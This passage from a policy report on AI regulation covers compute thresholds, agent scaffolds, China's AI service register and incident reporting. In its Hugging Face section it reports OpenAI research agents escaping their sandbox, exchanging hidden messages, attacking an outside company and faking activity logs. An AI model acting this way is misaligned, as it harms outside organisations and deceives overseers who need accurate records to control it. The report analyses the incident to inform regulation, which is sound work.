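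OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model that was still in training. Finally, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

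### Compute for the proof

The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 13 million, or 41 per second. OpenAI has not published the model's size. If it has 100 billion active parameters, the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter per token gives

2 × 10^11 × (1.3 × 10^11) = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 3,800 times less than California's threshold. OpenAI also had agents working on other problems, and all of them together wrote about 300 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, still about 1,700 times less than the threshold.

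These figures leave out the text that the agents read, and the model may be larger. Less favorable assumptions for the Navier–Stokes agents give higher totals:

| Assumption | Compute (FLOP) | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, written tokens only | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,800 times |
| The same model, with ten tokens read for each one written | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 times |
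| 1 trillion active parameters, with the same reading | 2.9 × 10^24 | 35 times |

Even the highest figure is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Whatever the figure, this compute counts only toward the EU's threshold, and only if OpenAI later trains a model on what the agents wrote.

Even if training the model required a notification in the EU, the Commission would not have learned from it what thousands of copies of the model could do together.

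OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Many companies and any government could afford that.

### What a scaffold adds

A model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the scaffold selects which earlier results to include in each new prompt. The scaffold also runs the web searches and programs the model requests, determines when to retry or stop, and can have the model check its own work.

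METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two common agent designs. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes one action at a time. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Adding agents can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools and total computing. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, a team of agents working independently scored 70% lower than a single agent. When total computing is fixed, each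 member of a team can do less work, and information gets lost when agents summarize their findings for each other. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks it already solved more than 45% of the time.

The Navier–Stokes problem suited a team much better. It was extremely hard, the agents could try many approaches at once, and Lean could catch errors in the final proof. OpenAI also wasn't limited to a single agent's budget.

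### Measuring the gain

To measure what a scaffold adds, researchers keep the model and the tasks the same and change only the scaffold. The gain in points depends on the test, so it is hard to compare across subjects. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into training compute:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

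C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute a developer would need to train a model that does equally well without the improvement.

GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute, so the scaffold helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. It required no extra training but used about 80 times as much inference compute. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which also included prompting and fine-tuning, helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase.

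These estimates describe the models of 2023 and rely on results that other researchers published for other purposes. The method also fails for many scaffolds. If a model without tools can't do a task at all, more training may never make up the difference, so C′ has no meaningful value. C′ has no meaningful value for Navier–Stokes either, because nobody knows how much more training a single agent would need to match 10,000.

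More recent studies compare scores, and the gains are largest when researchers replace a basic scaffold with an elaborate one. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best outside scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps only because the best systems were running out of harder problems to solve. On biology data, *SpatialBench* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold called Latch. Latch may be the benchmark makers' own product, and if so, it probably suits the test unusually well.

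*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on 100 software tasks ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Replacing a minimal scaffold with a full one raised three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within the same scaffold changed scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. However, the researchers chose three models of nearly equal ability, so the test does not show that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

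Good scaffolds differ much less from each other. METR found no significant difference between its own general scaffolds and the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success on software tasks, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. The scaffold had more effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

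These results are compatible if most of the gain comes from basic features such as tools, memory and retries. Programming scaffolds have had these for years, so further refinements add little. Developers have done less work on scaffolds for fields such as biology, so improvements there may add more.

Scaffolds may remain important as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found otherwise. On the harder of two sets of general office and research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds differed by 14 points, or by 28 after Starace removed runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the difference was about 6 points. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode, and the simplest scaffold had a different web tool, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

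### Why the laws see the model but not the system

The EU's AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model plus the components that make it usable, so an agent is a system. The duties on systemic risk apply to the model's provider, whereas the main duties for systems depend on what people use them for, such as hiring or credit decisions. The provider of a general-purpose research agent may therefore have few system-level duties, however capable the agent is. A company that only adds a scaffold to someone else's model does no training, so it does not reach the one-third limit that could make it the provider of a modified model.

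California's SB 53 has no separate category for systems, but it defines an AI model broadly enough that the term could cover an agent: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. However, the law applies only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP. A scaffold adds nothing to that total, so a model below the threshold stays below it even when 10,000 copies are connected. The same is true in New York and Illinois.

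OpenAI built the Navier–Stokes scaffold and ran it on its own model, so a regulator would at least know which company to ask. Often, though, a customer or an unrelated software company builds the scaffold. Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent built on a model below the compute threshold. The model appears safe in ordinary tests, but with web access and the ability to run code, it can search a network for weaknesses and try attacks until one works. Neither the model's developer nor the agent's builder would have crossed a compute threshold.

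Scaffolds also change much faster than models because they are ordinary software, which a builder can change every week. In less than four days, OpenAI's staff changed the agents' instructions, which problems the agents were assigned to, and the model itself.

### Testing with better scaffolds

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available, and treating the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. This would be a change even for government testers. For some cyber tests, AISI uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do, but keeps it so that it can compare models over time. A regulator could use a simple scaffold to follow trends and a strong one to decide whether a model is dangerous.

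The choice of scaffold could determine whether a capability-based reporting rule applies to a model. If a law required a report on any model that scored at least 50% on SpatialBench, Claude Opus 4.5 would be exempt when tested with the basic scaffold or Claude Code, but would have to be reported when tested with Latch.

Ranking models instead of setting a pass mark would help on some tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between model rankings from different scaffolds. It was 0.85 on one test but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing. The paper recommends testing each model in several scaffolds.

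Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score include a "harness card" listing the agent's tools, memory, step limits, checking methods and permissions. A government could require the card whenever a developer reports test results. Developers already have this information, so filling in the card would take little work. The card would not cover scaffolds that customers build later, but it would let an official recognize when a low score came from a weak setup.

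No regulator could routinely run tests as large as OpenAI's. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The work also required staff who could recognize a promising direction.

### A margin for later improvements

Since testers can't try every future scaffold, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with precautions starting before a model becomes dangerous. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts. A reporting rule could use the same approach to trigger reports early.

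It is hard to say how large the buffer should be. METR's comparison would justify almost none for software tasks, while the 23-point range on SpatialBench would justify a large one in biology. A buffer also works only if the model sometimes succeeds in the first test. If a single agent had failed at Navier–Stokes every time, lowering the pass mark from 50% to 10% would have given no warning. Smaller problems of the same kind may be more informative. For example, OpenAI concluded from the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem to pursue.

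### Reporting again after a change

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. A new scaffold probably does not count, because it leaves the model unchanged. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further and asks developers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, including through access to new tools.

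Requiring a report for every scaffold change would produce constant paperwork about minor software updates. A law could instead have developers repeat a fixed set of tests every three months with their best current scaffold, and report if the score had risen by more than a set amount. That amount would have to exceed ordinary measurement error. In Starace's experiment, a software fault alone changed the measured effect of the scaffolds on Claude Opus by 14 points. Quarterly testing would also miss a system that a company assembled and used within a week, as OpenAI did.

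### Registers of agents

Researchers already maintain a public list of 30 prominent agents, the *2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The researchers asked every company to correct its entries, but the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only four companies gave substantive comments.

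A government register could require companies to list each agent's underlying models, tools, permissions and most recent tests. An official who learned of a dangerous ability in one model could then see which products used that model. The present index relies mainly on public information about products, so it would not include a system like OpenAI's, which the company built for its own use. A government register would have the same gap unless it also covered internal systems.

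### Thousands of builders

The main objection to regulating scaffolds is that so many people make them. A single programmer can write one in an afternoon, whereas only a few companies can train a leading model. Registration and testing could cost a small company more than the agent, and a regulator would receive thousands of reports about customer-service bots. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who argue that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on model developers before regulating the companies that build on those models.

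Most of the remedies can follow that advice. Model developers can test with strong scaffolds, complete the harness cards, repeat the tests every few months and examine the products that use their models most. These steps leave out agents built on open models, which anyone can run without the developer's knowledge.

A government could also limit reporting to very large runs, such as those with thousands of agents working on one task. Few customers would spend millions of dollars on a single problem, and the company serving the model would notice if they did. But this rule could miss smaller runs that achieve a lot, such as the one that produced the Euler result. That run took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If its agents wrote tokens at the same average rate, they produced about 740 million, which would cost roughly $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

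## China's register of public AI services: release as the trigger

China has a national register of AI services, along with local lists of applications that run on registered models. A company must file when it offers certain generative AI services to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computing went into the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the register mainly to control the content that AI services produce, so it collects little information about how capable a model is.

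### Two filings for one product

The older part of the system is a register of algorithms, which began with rules from March 2022 on software that generates, recommends, ranks or filters online content, as lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. Rules from January 2023 on AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual characters extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind such services.

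The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, led to a second filing, for the service itself. Under this "dual filing", as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call it in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. Applications that only call a filed model, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), go on a separate local list.

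China's April 2023 draft rules would have required a security assessment before any generative AI service reached the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Companies file around the time of launch, after most of the training is done.

The Interim Measures leave the details of the assessment to other rules. Under Article 19, officials who inspect a service can ask where its training data came from, how workers labeled it and how the algorithm works. Companies must also include proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The Interim Measures don't require companies to report training compute or to test for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

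The lists have grown quickly:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two counts come from Cui (2025) and the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest comes from the CAC's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies filed about 50 new services a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025.

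### A tool for controlling content

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Article 9 makes a provider responsible as the producer of its service's output, and Article 14 requires it to stop illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities.

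Release is a sensible trigger for these purposes. A model available only inside the company cannot spread banned material to the public, and the risk grows with the audience. For the same reason, the register covers only services that could sway opinion. It would be a poor way to find the most capable models in China, but the CAC did not design it for that.

The CAC also acts against services after launch. The July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. That is over six times the combined number of entries on the two lists at the end of October, so most of those products cannot have been on either list. Some may not have needed to file.

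### What Article 2 leaves out

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without providing services to that public (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The law firm Han Kun (2023) also reads the Measures as excluding research and internal applications.

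The exemption covers use as well as development, so a company can train a model, give it to thousands of employees and have it write the code for its successor without filing anything. The exemption has no time limit and does not depend on the model's size, abilities or training compute.

Whether the Interim Measures apply also depends on where the customers are. A Chinese developer that offers a model only to customers abroad has no filing duty, because it doesn't serve the mainland public. A foreign company that serves people in China is covered, and Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take technical measures against a service that breaks the rules.

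The Interim Measures apply less clearly to open models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). A company that runs a public chatbot on K3 in mainland China is a provider under the Measures. A developer that only uploads the weights could argue that it isn't one, because Article 22 counts offering a model through an API as providing a service but does not mention publishing weights.

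### Changes up to late 2026

None of the later rules has moved the register's trigger to an earlier stage. The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and the January issue of 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) describes it as a foundation for AI governance. In its November 2026 notice, the CAC still cites the 2023 Interim Measures as the basis for the filings.

In July the CAC published a new draft of its general rules for internet services to match the revised law. 新华网's *事关互联网信息服务 国家网信办再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft adds a section on using AI to provide such services. The section covers the labeling of AI-generated content and the misuse of algorithms to manipulate public debate, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The official summary in 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) also mentions a stronger response to larger AI security risks.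 That could matter for very capable models, but the section still concerns services.

Rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July, also cover only services offered to the public in China, as Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. They require safety assessments. They exempt work assistants and scientific research services, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Yet such tools are among the most likely to show an advance in programming or science.

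A comprehensive AI law could change the trigger, but at the end of July China's main planning agency promised only to speed up work on such a law.

### New training methods and the register

The register covers public services even when their models took little compute to train. DeepSeek's R1 is below both the EU's 10^25 training-compute threshold and California's 10^26, but a public chatbot in mainland China that runs on R1 falls under the Interim Measures in the same way as one whose model took a hundred times as much compute. The Measures also apply if a company there offers the public a model distilled from R1, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters.

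The CAC's recent notices include services that run on the phone itself. Companies had filed seven by July and added three more in September and October. A phone model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a fiftieth of the threshold at which a developer must notify the European Commission. The Chinese register covers such a model once a company offers it to the public, and nobody has to calculate its training compute.

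Release is also much easier to check than training compute, because outsiders can see it. An inspector can open an app and see whether it produces text or images. The CAC tells applications already on the market to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Users and competitors can notice when the number is missing, and Article 18 gives users the right to report violations.

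Improvements after filing are harder to see. Article 17 provides for changes to an algorithm filing, but the November notice records a change to only one generative AI service in two months. The list already had 1,112 services at the start of that period, and only one of them improving is very unlikely. Companies may report upgrades in other ways or file a new version as a new service. Still, an official who relied on the list would not learn that a company had improved a model with reinforcement learning, or that it now used ten times as much computing on each answer.

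The list also does not rank its entries. A basic customer-service bot and the best model in the country each get one line, and the Interim Measures require no common test that would distinguish them. Someone looking for dangerous abilities would have to decide which of the 1,245 entries to test first. The EU's threshold should pick out a much smaller group, forecast at 165 models by the end of 2028.

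### Agents on the list

The local lists do part of what a register of agents would do. Because each application has to name its model, an official who learned that a model had a dangerous ability could find the public products that use it. But the official could not tell from the model's name what tools an application has, how long it can work on its own or how many copies cooperate. The same model could be used in both a recipe assistant and an agent that searches networks for security flaws.

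The Chinese government has started to address agents separately. A policy of May 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors and key industries. For agents used in office work and entertainment, it would rely mainly on self-assessment and reporting by companies. The policy also proposes exploring registration platforms where developers declare an agent's capabilities, how they deploy it and which certifications it holds. Those declarations would supply much of the information missing from the present lists. However, the policy only sets out plans and does not yet require developers to register agents. In July the government also began work on a mandatory national safety standard for agents.

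A November notice from China's industry ministry covers updates, which the generative AI register largely misses. It applies to phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled AI agents. 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that these devices need a risk assessment and testing before they connect to telecom networks. A company that later upgrades the agent online must draw up a plan and have experts assess the plan before users receive the upgrade. The notice thus has a second trigger after release, but only for consumer devices.

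If a Chinese company had done the same work as OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, none of these measures would have put it on a public list. The 10,000 agents served the company's own researchers, and the policy on agents does not clearly treat mathematics as a sensitive sector.

### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a Chinese company finishes training a very strong model in January. Its staff use the model for research, and in June they train a smaller model on its answers. In September the company launches a public chatbot based on the smaller model. The register would gain one entry, for the chatbot, at least seven months after the company finished the stronger model. The stronger model would never appear in the register if the company kept it in-house. The EU and California try to cover such models through compute notifications and summaries of internal-use assessments.

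Officials might still discover the teacher when they inspect the chatbot. If they ask, the company has to explain the sources of its training data, and an honest answer would reveal that a stronger model had written some of it. But under the Interim Measures, they can ask only once there is a public service to inspect, so this check would not apply if the company never released a student.

A release trigger also becomes less useful as companies find more valuable internal uses for their models. A developer that makes its money from a chatbot has to release good models to keep its customers, but one that uses AI agents to design better models or trade on financial markets can profit while keeping its best system private. The register could then keep growing while unlisted models moved further ahead of listed ones.

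### Ethics review before a project starts

China has one rule that applies during development. In April 2026, ten government agencies issued trial measures on ethics review for AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, including risks to human dignity, public order or health. A project's leader applies to an ethics committee before work begins. The application describes the project's funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. It must generally review approved projects at least once a year.

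Companies and universities set up their own committees, so most of this information stays within the organization. Government departments organize a second review by outside experts only for projects on an official list. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, reports that the measures single out systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, mental state or health. Geopolitechs also lists technologies that can mobilize public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions. A general model that a company trains to prove theorems or find software flaws does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

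Projects that regulators have already approved in relevant areas can skip the expert review, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). This avoids duplicate work for services that go through the CAC. An in-house model has no such approval, so its project would still need review if it were on the list. The system is still at an early stage, and the government began a pilot in selected provinces in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

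The industry and science ministries can change the list as needed, and could use it to learn about unreleased models without waiting for the AI law. If they added the training or internal use of the most capable general models, officials would learn about a project through the expert review before the project began. But the ministries would first have to define "most capable". For a model that does not yet exist, they would probably have to use planned training compute or the company's own forecast of the model's abilities.

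## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: an incident before release

A model can harm outsiders without being released to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had not released and did not plan to. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but no American law clearly required it to.

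### From the first signs to disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. In May and June the company was training several research models with reinforcement learning. It had blocked internet access and kept the agents apart in many of the training environments, but some agents found ways to get online and leave each other messages. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team repaired the service, but the managers in charge did not know about the messages, and hacking tests resumed.

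The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face figures quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a hearing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the shared messages and 700 joined the attack. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

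Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part in the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as "even more capable", and it later added that the two were comparable in scale. If that means they took similar amounts of training compute, a compute figure would not have distinguished the research model from GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule triggered by public release would not have applied to the research model, because it had not been released.

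### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois use the same definition, but their laws were not yet in force. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the definition's four categories:

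| Category | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | Far less harm |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no death or injury |
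| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly, but three conditions apply |

Loss of control is the closest description of what happened, but it counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The remaining category, deception, counts only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

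Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence became stronger on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, the two groups found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

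On the second condition, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Some of the behavior also happened outside any evaluation, because the agents had left their first messages during training.

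Arnold and Llerena think the third condition is the hardest to meet, because a breach with little financial damage and no injuries does far less harm than 50 deaths. There is a reasonable case against their view. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the catastrophic risks SB 53 addresses include autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control. The breach was a small example of both, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

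California's emergency office decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The evidence of faked logs came out 16 days later.

Arnold and Llerena have a more general objection to the definition. Nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much more dangerous it is, without an investigation. But the developer has to answer those questions to decide whether to file the report that might prompt one.

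A mandatory report after the break-in would have added little. The state laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI published more than that two days after its alert. A report on what staff saw in late May would have been much more useful. With a 15-day deadline, it would have reached the state by about mid-June, roughly a month before the break-in. But the agents had harmed no one by then, and what the team saw did not clearly fit any of the four categories.

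### The compute threshold or the definition?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, gives another explanation for why California's law did not apply. He says the state's own review attributed this to the compute threshold.

The two explanations concern different steps in the law. The model must first count as a frontier model, which means its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and the event must then belong to one of the four categories. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model involved, so outsiders can't tell whether they count as frontier models.

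The review is most likely *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. According to the official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends expanding incident reporting and having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Broader incident reporting would address the definition, and standards for all companies could address the compute threshold. The summary does not mention training compute, so it neither confirms nor contradicts McCandlish's account.

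The definition is the better-supported explanation for the Hugging Face case. Lawyers pointed to it within days, and on the state's reading the breach would not have been reportable regardless of how much compute the models had used. The compute threshold may also have been an obstacle to reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local interpreted this as referring to the level of threat, but she may at least as plausibly have meant compute.

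The compute threshold could matter more for Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. If those models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a broader definition of an incident alone would not have made these cases reportable. California would also have had to change which models or companies the law covers, a question that is part of its planned revision.

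### What California learns about internal use

The risk summaries that large developers send California, normally every three months, cover the internal use of unreleased models. The clause that requires them calls for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, as quoted in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting portal guide from Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

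The clause sets no minimum standard for these assessments. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess such risks, so a company could not easily ignore the subject, but it chooses its own methods. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only what they have assessed, they have a reason to assess less, or less rigorously.

The state also receives only a summary of the assessment, and the California Legislature exempted these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests. The exemption protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from checking whether companies are filing anything. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict sharing these assessments with other governments, although federal agencies are better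 equipped to handle national security threats.

The whole episode could also have fallen between two quarterly summaries, because only 70 days passed between the agents' first message, on 12 May, and OpenAI's disclosure. A summary at the end of June would have come after staff noticed the first signs and before the attack. But it would have included those signs only if someone had already assessed them as a catastrophic risk, and the managers who dealt with the July outage did not even know about the messages.

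### Does the EU's law reach a model nobody sells?

OpenAI notified European authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the Act made the breach reportable but may not do so for future incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably made the Act easier to apply, because that model was already on the market. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the possibility that the European rules do not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

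*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes the opposite view, warning companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. The Act's text supports both sides. Its duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also exempts a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

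Under the broad reading, that last sentence would cover the research model if it belonged to the systemic-risk class. Under the narrow reading, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release is clearly research. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by themselves, so the question will probably remain open until the EU's Court of Justice decides it. If a company used an unreleased model to write code for its products or train their successors, it would be harder to argue that the model was not essential to anything the company sells.

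Even when the EU rules clearly apply, they do not guarantee a thorough investigation. GovAI notes that the rules do not require an independent inquiry or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

### How far ahead internal models are

The delay between internal use and release varies widely. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another model involved in the summer's events belonged to the same family as Astra. So OpenAI was already testing that family in July, while Quiroz-Gutierrez still described Astra as upcoming on 25 August. The public will probably never use the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI deactivated it and encrypted its weights.

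In the capability scores that Anthropic published in December, its unreleased model of November was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which it released the same month. Epoch AI's public index has recently risen about 14 points a year, and at that pace the gap corresponds to about six months of progress. This is only an approximation because the two indexes are not identical.

A limited release makes the gap harder to define. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public but gave selected companies access to find and fix flaws in important software. Under SB 53, giving third parties access to a model for that purpose would probably count as deployment, and the developer would have to publish a transparency report if the model was above the compute threshold.

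Internal models can also be more dangerous than released ones of equal ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap in ability between internal and released models to grow as companies use their best models to speed up their own research.

### Proposals for earlier reports

Arnold and Llerena would base incident reporting on how much an event could change the government's understanding of risk. Companies would report when a model showed unexpected behavior or advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or when safety or security measures failed. Loss of control and theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena would also have companies report periodically on unreleased models, with minimum standards for the assessments. Periodic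 reports give companies less reason to rush their tests before a launch.

GovAI goes further on investigations. It recommends reporting near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent inquiries into the most serious ones. The August inquiry was voluntary. According to Mission Local, it covered only 18 days from late June to mid-July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

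OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it became law, made its own proposal on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defines these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information.

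These proposals would have produced very different reports on the Hugging Face breach. The dates below assume that incident reports keep SB 53's 15-day deadline and that periodic reports are due at the end of each calendar quarter:

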